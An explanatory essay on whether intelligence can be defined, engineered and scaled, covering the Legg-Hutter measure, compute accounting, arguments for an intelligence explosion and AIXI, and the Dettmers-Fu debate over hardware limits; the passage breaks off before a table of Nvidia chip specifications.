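# Whether intelligence can be engineered and scaled, and the physical limits on doing so

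## What intelligence, computing power and scaling mean here

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make machines do what takes intelligence in people and animals. Its leading systems today are neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts these values using text, images and other data. For more than a decade, developers have improved these systems largely by making them bigger and using more computation, a practice they call scaling. How much further scaling can go depends partly on what intelligence is and partly on the physics of computing: how much energy computers use, how much heat they give off, and how fast signals travel between their parts.

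Debates about whether intelligence can be engineered and scaled usually involve several of the following claims at once. Each claim can be true or false independently of the others.

1. Intelligence comes in degrees, so that it makes sense to call one system more intelligent than another, even when the two are as unlike as a dog and a chess program.
2. People can find a method for building it.
3. A system built by that method becomes more intelligent when its makers add resources, chiefly computation and data.
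4. Physics limits those resources, and so limits how far the adding can go.

A company could build a machine as able as a person and then find that a thousand times more hardware adds almost nothing to its ability. Or intelligence could turn out to be a bundle of unrelated skills that each improve with more hardware but can't sensibly be added into a total. Nobody denies that physics sets some limit, but people disagree about how far away it is. If training runs keep growing at the pace of recent years, they would reach a ceiling ten times above today's largest runs in under two years, and one a billion times above them in about thirteen.

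Three positions recur in the debate. The first is that intelligence is a natural process that people can understand, build into machines and then increase by adding resources. The second is that computing hardware is already close to its physical limits, so computing power can't increase much further. The third is that either intelligence is not a single quantity that can increase, or a lack of it is not what limits progress.

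### A measure of intelligence

Intelligence here means the ability to reach goals across many different tasks. This wording follows *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter looked for what existing definitions had in common. They surveyed about 70 definitions, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Their own definition concerns only results, so whether a machine understands what it is doing matters only to the extent that understanding changes how well it performs.

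They express the definition mathematically by describing every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two coins will land heads and wins a dollar for a right guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count and changes its guess will earn more than one that does not, and should therefore score higher on a measure of intelligence.

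The Legg-Hutter score adds up such rewards over all tasks:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning the rule by which it picks its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one task, and E is the set of all tasks that a computer program could describe, with the condition that the total reward in a task never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in task μ, a number between 0 and 1. It is an expected value because tasks may involve chance.
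- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the task: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A long random string almost never has a description much shorter than itself.
- Υ, a capital upsilon, is the score.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves a task's weight for every extra bit of complexity. Tasks need unequal weights because an infinite number of them cannot all count equally in a finite sum. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because it builds in Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 is the wrong answer on an intelligence test. An agent that tries simple patterns first will do well on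 average under these weights.

Suppose the only tasks were the coin game, with a complexity of 3 bits, and chess, with a complexity of 10 bits. Real descriptions would be much longer, and the rewards below are invented.

| Agent | Reward in the coin game (weight 1/8) | Reward in chess (weight 1/1,024) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess specialist | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Simple learner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.063 |

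The learner plays terrible chess but still scores about 64 times higher. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, below a trivial program that keeps a table of which action worked after which observation. The trivial program can pick up simple regularities almost anywhere, while Deep Blue can only play chess. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, ranks highest on their scale.

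The score has two serious defects. First, no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers can only approximate a real system's score by testing it on a sample of tasks. Second, the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Changing the language shifts every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but each bit doubles or halves a task's weight. If the language had chess built in but not coins, the specialist in the table could get the top score. Legg and Hutter expect the choice of language to matter little for highly capable agents, but concede that they have no elegant solution. They also quote the psychologist Anne Anastasi's older objection to any single scale, that intelligence is a composite of several functions.

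For these reasons the score is more useful for defining "more intelligent" than for measuring intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI beyond the human level that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses it this way. The paper takes from the score the idea of a continuum from trivial programs to AIXI, but does not try to calculate where any real machine falls on it.

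The definition deliberately leaves out the resources an agent uses. Legg and Hutter argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not be more intelligent than the human merely because its brain was smaller. Separating ability from resources matters for scaling because it makes it possible to ask how fast ability rises with resources.

### Counting computation

Researchers count AI computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a basic step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers that may have fractional parts. Compute, used as a noun, is the amount of computation available or used. FLOP measures a quantity and is easily confused with FLOP per second (often written FLOPS), which measures a rate. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares them to a stock and a flow, like the litres in a tank and the litres per minute through a pipe.

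The research institute Epoch AI, which keeps public records of AI computing, gives a worked case in its guide *Estimation*. OpenAI trained iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 chip-days on a chip called the V100. Each V100 can perform at most 125 trillion operations a second. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so Epoch AI assumes that they reached 30% of that peak. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the sum is

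2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

At that rate, a single chip would have needed almost seven years to perform the same total, and 2,500 chips would have needed one day. When the hardware is unknown but the model's design is public, Epoch AI estimates the total from the design. For the usual kind of language model, the rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Running the model forward takes two of the six, and working out how to adjust it takes the other four. A model with 10 billion parameters that trained on a trillion tokens would have used about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

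Numbers of this size are easier to compare in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and six are a factor of a million. The language model Grok 4 had the largest training run known to Epoch AI. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 60,000 times as much as iGPT-L, which is a little under five orders of magnitude. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or one every 17 months. Orders of magnitude also suit the data because the estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of three in the estimates it is confident about, and of about thirty in its most speculative ones.

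Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. It counts software progress as extra hardware, because programmers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea to two OpenAI language models, GPT-2 from 2019 and GPT-4 from 2023. Training compute rose about 11,000-fold between them, and better training algorithms added a further factor of perhaps 5 to 50. Together these give an increase of 55,000 to 550,000 times, which they round, slightly high, to between a hundred thousand and a million. For current growth, Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly factors of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from higher spending and 3 from better algorithms. The product is a little over 11, which they describe as roughly tenfold a year.

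Effective compute is a convenient measure, but it can mislead because it implies a fixed exchange rate between better software and more hardware, which may not exist. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain from a new algorithm as a function f(C), where the new algorithm needs compute C/f(C) to perform as well as the old one does with C. Since f can vary with C, an improvement might reduce the compute needed by a factor of two in a small run and twenty in a large one, in which case a gain measured at one scale would be a poor guide to the gain at another.

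The compute discussed so far is training compute, which developers use once, before anyone uses the model. Test-time compute is what the finished model uses to work on a particular problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, lists the main ways of using it: longer deliberation, several attempts at the same question, a search through partial solutions, and checking or re-ranking the answers. To some extent, test-time and training compute can replace each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that Jones (2021) found that, in a simple board game, ten times more training compute reduced the test-time compute needed by a factor of about fifteen. Developers forecast how much training will improve a model with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its compute, size and data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*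 (2026) treats these laws as observed regularities that could break down beyond the range already tried.

### Larger, faster or more numerous

Someone with extra compute can use it to build a larger model, run the same model faster, or run more copies of it. People often speak of "scaling AI" without specifying which of these they mean, although the three are quite different.

A larger model has more parameters and usually trains on more data, in the hope that it can do things the smaller one could not do at all. A faster model produces the same answers sooner. Copies do the same work in parallel. Genewein and colleagues point out that copying an AI can include its memory as well as its program, so when one instance has learned a job, every copy made from it can do the job without learning it again. People can't be copied this way, so a firm that wants a second experienced engineer has to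 find or train one.

The Legg-Hutter score treats the three unequally. It measures performance over turns rather than time, so an agent that takes a year over each move scores the same as one that makes identical moves in a second. Extra speed raises the score only if the agent uses it to think further before each move, although in practice speed also matters because real tasks have deadlines. Copies raise the score only when the whole group counts as one agent, and the increase depends on how well the work divides. In 1999 Kasparov won a chess game against "the world", a team of tens of thousands who voted on each move after four strong players had suggested options. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the game to show that a more capable mind can be worth an enormous number of less capable ones, but a single game of chess is a favourable case for that conclusion because it divides badly among many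 players.

They also estimate how quickly the number of copies could grow. By their figures from 2025, the compute available for running models rises about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. If developers used all of these gains to run more copies, the number of AI workers at a fixed level of ability could rise 25-fold each year. In practice, developers would use some of the gains for better models or longer reasoning, as they do now.

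The three also face different physical limits. Independent copies can sit in separate buildings, so they mainly need electricity and cooling. A faster model is limited by latency, the time a signal takes to travel from one place to another. A larger model faces both problems, because its parts have to keep exchanging data while it runs.

### AGI and superintelligence

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) may refer to systems of different ability, because writers define the term differently. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system about as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be well above human level at many things, since AI systems reached that level in some areas long before they became general. Other writers, such as MacAskill and Moorhouse, reserve the term for more capable systems that match at least the 90th percentile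 of skilled adults.

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence, or ASI, as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each excels in only one field. The standard for comparison is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, or hundreds of thousands of person-years in total. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them in a tenth of the time or less. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise the standard would rise with every new tool, and they could in principle meet any challenge by first building a superintelligence and giving it the problem.

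The two thresholds are therefore very far apart, and a machine that equalled human experts in every field without surpassing them would fall between them. A superintelligence would still have to wait for any experiment it could not simulate, and could not send a signal faster than light. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working together rather than one enormous model, which leaves open whether it would come from larger models or from more copies of models no cleverer than a person.

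## The case that intelligence can be understood, built and scaled

People who expect machines to become far more intelligent than humans usually start from the human brain. Their argument has four premises:

1. The brain is a physical system, and it does all of a person's thinking on 10 to 20 watts, about the power of a small laptop.
2. Evolution produced the brain blindly, by variation and selection.
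3. Researchers who search deliberately can find what evolution came upon blindly.
4. Once researchers have a working method, they can run it on far more hardware than fits in a skull, and the result will be more intelligent than any person.

Premises 1 to 3 imply only that people could build a machine about as intelligent as they are. Premise 4 goes further, claiming that the method can run on more hardware and that the result will be proportionally more intelligent. Hardly anyone doubts the first claim, at least within physical limits. The second is much less clear, and no version of the argument has established it.

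### How the argument developed

The statistician I. J. Good made an early version of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Today the process is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

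Good thought that designers would first have to understand more about the brain, or thought, or both, though not everything. He thought they could do without a complete theory of meaning, because a large artificial neural network could learn the meanings of words through reward and punishment, much as a child does. He also expected the machine to be massively parallel, because the brain has billions of neurons working at once, even though computers would soon pulse perhaps a million times faster than neurons. Good was roughly right about the design, since today's leading systems are neural networks running on many processors in parallel. But he expected the machine too early, thinking it more likely than not that it would exist before the end of the twentieth century.

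Good's version of premise 4 was a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, since people can make human brains more easily by having children. Good answered that if engineers could build such a machine, they could fairly probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He gave no argument for that figure. Twice the money might buy twice as many artificial neurons, or a second machine of the same ability, and neither would obviously produce a mind that far surpasses every human.

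In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) divided the argument into three steps that an opponent could deny separately. There will be AI at the human level, then AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and then AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He supported the first step with the argument from evolution and with the argument that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Some philosophers object that a simulated brain would lack consciousness or real understanding. Chalmers set this objection aside by counting only behaviour, as the Legg-Hutter score does. Someone who believes that a non-physical mind steers the brain can still reject the first step. Chalmers did not rule out such a mind, but he saw little evidence for it.

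For the second step, Chalmers asked whether the method that first produces human-level AI will be "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Simulating a brain has a similar problem, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Learning algorithms look extendible, since researchers can improve the algorithm or prolong the learning. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, and their developers have been doing both for more than a decade, so the method seems to be extendible.

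Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute restated the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. One page of the supplement, *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, compares intelligence to the movement of living bodies, which once seemed just as mysterious but turned out to depend on ordinary physical processes. Brains produce intelligence, so physics allows it. Another page, *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, argues that even if machines could not easily reproduce some part of human reasoning, they might do the same work in another way, as Deep Blue did when it found winning chess moves by a process very unlike Kasparov's.

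None of these writers sees a reason for progress to stop at the human level. The essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* attributes that level to accidents of biology, such as the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that can pass through a birth canal, neither of which constrains machines. Chalmers adds that it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had only recently reached the maximum possible intelligence.

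### What evolution's success shows

Evolution's success doesn't suggest that intelligence is easy to find unless evolution would have succeeded most of the time. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that people can't tell from their own existence alone how often evolution would succeed, because of an observation selection effect. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the people who exist will find that evolution produced them, because there is nobody to notice on the planets where it failed to produce intelligence.

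Whether existing still counts as evidence depends on an unsettled question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Someone who knows all this finds herself in one of the first ten rooms and has to guess how the coin landed.

- Under the self-sampling assumption, she reasons as if she were a random draw from all the people who exist. Heads would put everyone in the first ten rooms and tails would put only one person in a hundred there, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails.
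- The self-indication assumption adds that her existence is itself evidence for the outcome with more people. Tails creates 100 times as many people, which exactly cancels the advantage of heads and makes the odds even.

The self-indication assumption fully rescues the evolutionary argument. There would be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us if intelligence evolves easily as there would be if it doesn't, so the assumption multiplies the odds of easy evolution by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Almost no biological discovery could outweigh that factor, which is a good reason to distrust the assumption. It also implies that anyone who gives the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must be certain that we live in one. Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence favours neither hypothesis, so deciding between them requires evidence that the selection effect doesn't guarantee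 we would see.

Intelligence in animals outside the human line is one kind of evidence that intelligence can be built. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants, whose lines separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago respectively, also use tools. Any planet with observers must have had one lineage that led to them, but its other lineages did not need to become intelligent. Evolving a brain like a crow's from the first nervous systems was therefore probably not very hard.

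This evidence doesn't show that the earliest or latest steps toward human intelligence were likely. The common ancestor already had neurons, which evolved only once on Earth and may have required enormous luck. No other living species has gone from a crow's abilities to a human's. Octopus brains may also work in a way that evolution could not have extended to human-level intelligence.

Shulman and Bostrom draw further evidence from when intelligence evolved on Earth. They call an evolutionary change a hard step if its expected waiting time is longer than the period in which the Earth can support life. That period is about 5.5 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain. If intelligence requires n hard steps in sequence, the chance of completing them within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. Of the planets that complete all the steps in time, the share that do so in the first 80% of the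 period, as the Earth did, is therefore 0.8ⁿ. For seven steps this share is 0.21, the figure Robin Hanson reached in 1998, so the Earth's timing would be only mildly surprising, while for 100 steps it is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

So there were probably only a few hard steps. On planets where intelligence evolves, these steps tend to be spread fairly evenly through time, hundreds of millions of years apart. It is therefore very unlikely that more than one has occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged. The timing is also evidence that intelligence is not very easy to evolve, because otherwise it should have appeared much earlier in the Earth's history.

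Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution, but not severely. The most improbable steps could well have come early, such as the origin of life or of complex cells, which AI developers do not have to repeat. It would be more worrying if the improbable step were the evolution of neurons, although computer models of single neurons have predicted their behaviour quite well.

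Even if intelligence was easy for evolution, it could still be beyond researchers, because evolution had a vast number of trials. Shulman and Bostrom estimated what it would take to rerun them on a computer. They put the number of neurons alive at any one time at around 10²⁵, about a tenth of them in insects. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, at 1,000 FLOP per second for each neuron, a computer would need to perform

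10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷ FLOP per second.

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating the evolution of intelligence in a year-long run would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, depending on how detailed the model of a neuron is. Even at the bottom of that range, the year's total would be about 3 × 10³⁸ FLOP, or about 600 billion times the compute that trained Grok 4. Intelligent shortcuts would reduce the compute needed, since evolution had no goal of producing intelligence and mostly selected for other things, such as immune systems. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

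AI developers have since built capable systems without rerunning evolution, and their results are better evidence for premise 3 than anything in the fossil record. Genewein and colleagues report that by 2026, AI systems had constructed a proof that solutions to the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in a finite time, and had translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. However, developers train such systems largely on human writing, so their search started from the output of brains that evolution had already made. Their success shows that people can build very capable machines today, but it is weaker evidence of how hard it would be to find intelligence from nothing.

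### What more hardware adds

Good's chain of machines designing better machines works only if each improvement in intelligence leads to another of similar size. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis and considers it the most promising place to attack the argument. If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence rises more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. Both series begin with a 10% gain, so the first generation alone would not show which one was under way.

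Chalmers replies that small differences in ability among humans already seem to make large differences to what they design. Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. The example shows that a gain in intelligence can have a large effect on design, but not that the effect would repeat in each later generation.

The proportionality thesis also seems to require a single scale of intelligence, but Chalmers shows that a narrower version of the argument does not. It requires an ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first, such as scientific reasoning. If better programmers can always build still better programmers, programming ability will grow, and scientific reasoning will grow to the extent that the two are linked. How closely they are linked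 in machines is an open question, since abilities that go together in humans may not do so in systems with a different design.

More hardware can also make a machine think faster. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate by how much. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, and even a fast neuron fires only about a hundred times a second. If a machine needed 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single firing, it would still be

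10⁹ ÷ (1,000 × 100) = 10,000 times faster than a brain.

At that speed it would get through a year of human thought in about 53 minutes. The estimate covers only passing on a signal. It leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, for which Yudkowsky and Soares know of no agreed figure, as well as energy and the time needed to move data between chips. The argument is about what physics might permit and does not describe any existing machine.

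Faster computers could speed up the design of still faster ones, just as more intelligent machines could design still more intelligent ones. Chalmers credits this idea to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and AI designers run on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and infinitely many would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the series long before then. Even without those limits, the designers would only get faster, which Chalmers does not count as a gain in intelligence.

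Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones, all of which grow with more compute. The last column of the table sorts the advantages by what each mainly adds.

| Advantage | What it means | What it mainly adds |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | A language model can take in several books in seconds | Speed |
| Internal processing speed | More hardware can shorten each step of thought or allow more steps at once | Speed, and quality if the system uses the time to think further |
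| Memory | The system can keep far more in view at once and memorise large parts of the internet | Quality |
| Substrate independence | The system can move to a faster or more efficient computer | Nothing by itself, but it gives access to the other gains |
| Exact copying | Each copy has the original's program and everything it has learned | Numbers |
| Shared learning | Copies can exchange records of their experience, or the adjustments they made in response to it | Quality, because each copy learns from all the others |

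Memory makes the clearest difference to quality. A programmer who can keep an entire codebase in mind may notice a conflict between two distant parts that anyone reading it piece by piece would miss. Shared learning also improves each copy, although Genewein and colleagues note that watching a record of someone else's decisions is sometimes not enough to learn how to make good ones.

Faster input may even have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence, who argues that people think in deep abstractions partly because they can communicate so little of what goes on in their heads and have to compress it. Machines that can communicate much faster may not need to compress and may never learn to do it as well. Training on human text seems to pass on many human abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues are unsure whether that is enough.

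Copying is the easiest advantage to use, and it can make a large difference even though each individual system stays exactly as intelligent as before. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload is falling fourfold a year. If that continued, a workload that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than now, would together amount to a superintelligence. If they are right, copies alone would be enough to produce one, and much of the doubt about premise 4 would no longer matter. They say it is an open research question whether large groups of near-identical systems work together well enough for this.

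### AIXI, the theoretical maximum

AIXI, the agent at the top of the Legg-Hutter scale, shows what unlimited computing power could achieve in principle. In an example with invented numbers, a machine has two levers and ten turns remain. The left lever always gives half a point, and nobody has tried the right one.

1. **Weighing hypotheses.** AIXI considers every computer program that could describe the machine, and weights each one as the Legg-Hutter score weights tasks, with half the weight for each extra bit. Suppose that only two programs fit what it has seen. In one, 3 bits long, the right lever never pays. In the other, 5 bits long, it always pays one point. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which correspond to probabilities of 80% and 20%.
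2. **Updating.** After each observation, AIXI discards the programs that the observation contradicts. Where programs involve chance, it shifts probability towards those that made the observation more likely. If the right lever pays once, the 5-bit program goes from 20% to certainty.
3. **Planning.** AIXI works out the expected reward of every possible plan, including how it would respond to what it learned along the way, and takes the first action of the best one. Pulling the left lever ten times earns 5 points. Trying the right lever once and then keeping to the better of the two earns, on average, 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 9 × 0.5 = 5.6 points. AIXI therefore tries the right lever.

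On that first turn, the right lever has an expected value of only 0.2 points, against 0.5 for the left, but AIXI tries it because the information will be useful later. With three turns left, AIXI would stay with the left lever because it would have too little time to benefit from the discovery. AIXI doesn't need a separate rule about when to explore, because its planning already accounts for the later value of information.

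AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score because it always chooses the plan with the best average reward, using the same weights as the score. No other agent can do better on average, although a specialist can beat it at a particular task. AIXI's method of prediction also makes the fewest mistakes on average across all computable environments. This sets a minimum on the data any intelligence needs, and even AIXI has to try an action to find out what it does.

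Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the objection that an average over every computable world is a strange thing to care about, since people only need machines to work in this one. But narrowing the set of worlds would require strong assumptions about which ones matter.

No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to find every program that fits its observations, and some programs run forever without producing a result. No general method can identify these programs in advance. An approximation can consider only programs up to a certain length and cut each one off after a certain number of steps. More compute allows higher limits, so the approximation is guaranteed to improve.

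The approximation needs an enormous amount of compute, because the number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit of length. Multiplying the compute by a million lets it consider programs about 20 bits longer, which is less than three characters of ordinary text. Planning adds to the compute needed, because with two possible actions and two possible responses on each turn, looking one turn further ahead quadruples the number of futures to examine.

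AIXI therefore supports premise 4 only in a weak form. With the right algorithm, more compute always brings more intelligence, but under brute force the compute needed rises exponentially with each equal gain in intelligence. Genewein and colleagues observe that brute force fails in practice in nearly every realistic domain, even chess. The large gains have come from searching more efficiently, for example by estimating how good a position is without playing out every continuation. More refined approximations to AIXI exist but remain impractical.

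Language models may be a way to approach the same ideal with less compute. They are trained to predict text, and a model that predicts well has in effect found a compact description of the patterns in its data, much as AIXI favours short programs. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training on enough varied data approximates AIXI's method of prediction with limited compute, and that search and planning at the time of use would supply the rest. They think this is a reason to expect that present methods could achieve much more, but regard the argument as incomplete. Today's models are still weak at learning continually, at very long tasks and at robust planning. The theory also doesn't specify how much intelligence a given amount of compute would produce in models of this kind, so that can only be found by experiment.

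## The case that computing hardware is close to its ceiling

More compute can only bring more intelligence while the supply lasts, and Tim Dettmers expects it to run short within a couple of years. Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is best known for methods that let neural networks run on less precise numbers. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues that forecasts of superintelligence treat computation as an abstract idea, when it is a physical process whose hardware has almost stopped improving.

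Dettmers thinks today's AI is useful. In an essay a month later, he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90% of code and text, and disclosed that an AI model had written over 95% of that essay, mostly from his dictation.

### Dettmers's argument

A computer has to combine numbers that are close together and fetch numbers from further away. Smaller transistors have made combining very efficient, but fetching has improved much less because it becomes far less efficient as the distance grows. Dettmers gives the example of a processor's caches, which are small stores of memory. They all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because they are further from the circuits that do the arithmetic. Memory now takes up most of a chip's area. Dettmers thinks a manufacturer could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations a second, but that no memory could supply it with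 data fast enough to make it useful.

His second premise is that linear progress needs exponential resources, so each equal improvement takes several times the resources of the last. His main example is particle physics, where experiments now cost billions of dollars and mostly rule theories out. He thinks AI escaped this problem for years because the chips it runs on, graphics processing units (GPUs), were improving exponentially.

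According to Dettmers, that improvement is over. He claims that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018, and that manufacturers have since relied on features they can add only once:

- tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time
- high-bandwidth memory, stacked close to the processor
- hardware that moves blocks of data without occupying the main processor
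- shorter number formats, first 16 bits, then 8, then 4.

A chip that stores each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 can hold four times as many parameters in the same memory, fetch four times as many per second, and do roughly four times as much arithmetic. But 4 bits can represent only 16 values. Dettmers, who has researched which formats lose the least accuracy for their size, concludes that any further change will only trade memory against speed. Two more halvings would reach a single bit, which would add at most another factor of about four, even if models still worked at that precision.

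Dettmers expects improvements in how chips work together in a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years" of scaling. He thinks a superintelligence could not extend this by much, because it could not greatly speed up memory development and manufacturing, and because the transformer, the standard design for language models, is already close to physically optimal.

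Dettmers's title claims more than his hardware argument could establish. He counts a system as AGI only if it can also do physical work, and he argues separately that robots will have little impact because data from the physical world costs too much to collect. Genewein and colleagues use a definition that covers only cognitive tasks, so a machine could count as AGI under it without doing any physical work.

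### Fu's reply

Dan Fu of the University of California, San Diego, replied with an essay called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu is also vice-president of kernels at Together AI, a company that sells computing for AI and therefore gains if customers expect more computing to pay off. Kernels are the low-level programs that control how a chip carries out each operation. The company's summary, Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), gives his three main points:

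1. Large training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and inference (running a finished model) often uses less than 10%.
2. The models available in late 2025 had been trained on older hardware. Clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest chips had not yet had their effect.
3. Existing models are already useful for difficult work, including writing fast kernels with human guidance.

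Better software could make a training run at most five times larger on the same chips, by raising utilisation from 20% to 100%. A more realistic 40% would double it. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, so perfect utilisation would equal one year of growth, and 40% would equal about five months.

The room for improvement in inference looks larger, but some of it may be unachievable. As Epoch AI explains, a language model processes a prompt all at once and then generates its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory, and it performs only about two operations per parameter. Most of the arithmetic circuits are idle while the parameters arrive. Fu's low utilisation figures therefore partly result from the memory problem that Dettmers describes, which faster arithmetic would not fix.

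Software can reduce the waiting by handling many users' requests together, so the chip fetches each parameter once for all of them. Dettmers likewise notes that large models run efficiently only with many users. He also expects better software to make small deployments just as efficient, so he and Fu agree that programmers can still get more out of existing chips.

Fu's second point delays the ceiling without removing it, since newer clusters can only produce their gains once. His third point allows for a small case of recursive self-improvement. If AI can write better kernels, it can improve the hardware utilisation of later AI systems. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), Fu said that agents had already become useful for writing kernels, which the programme called the "final boss" of programming. But better kernels cannot raise utilisation above 100%, so these gains are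 also limited.

### Physics, engineering and economics

Dettmers presents nearly all of his claims as physical limits, but most of them depend at least partly on what engineers can design or what buyers will pay.

| Claim | Kind | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Moving data costs more over longer distances | Physics | Nothing, although designers can shorten the distances |
| Number formats below 4 bits bring no clear gain | Engineering | A training method that works well with 1 or 2 bits |
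| Improvements at the level of the rack run out by 2027 | Engineering | Better packaging or networks |
| Chips no longer improve in performance per dollar | Engineering and economics | Better chips, or lower profit margins |
| Only one or two years of scaling remain | Mostly economics | Investors who will pay more, or algorithms that need less compute |

The last claim matters most for the debate but has the weakest support. Dettmers calls it a physical limit, but he gives no calculation of the power, chips or money that would run out. Computing does have physical limits, including the Landauer limit on the energy needed to erase a bit, but he doesn't show in his essay that chips will reach one by 2027.

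### What chips have done since 2018

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate it doubles every 21 months. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

These figures count bit-operations, meaning the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that halves the length of its numbers and doubles its operations per second gets the same score, so shorter formats alone can't explain the gain. However, the comparison starts before Dettmers's supposed peak. Nvidia introduced tensor cores in 2017 with the V100, which was about six times as fast as the P100 at 16-bit arithmetic. Excluding that jump leaves a gain of about 34 times for the years since.

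Nvidia's specifications allow a stricter test because they list peak speeds for the same 16-bit format across generations. The last column shows speed divided by power.

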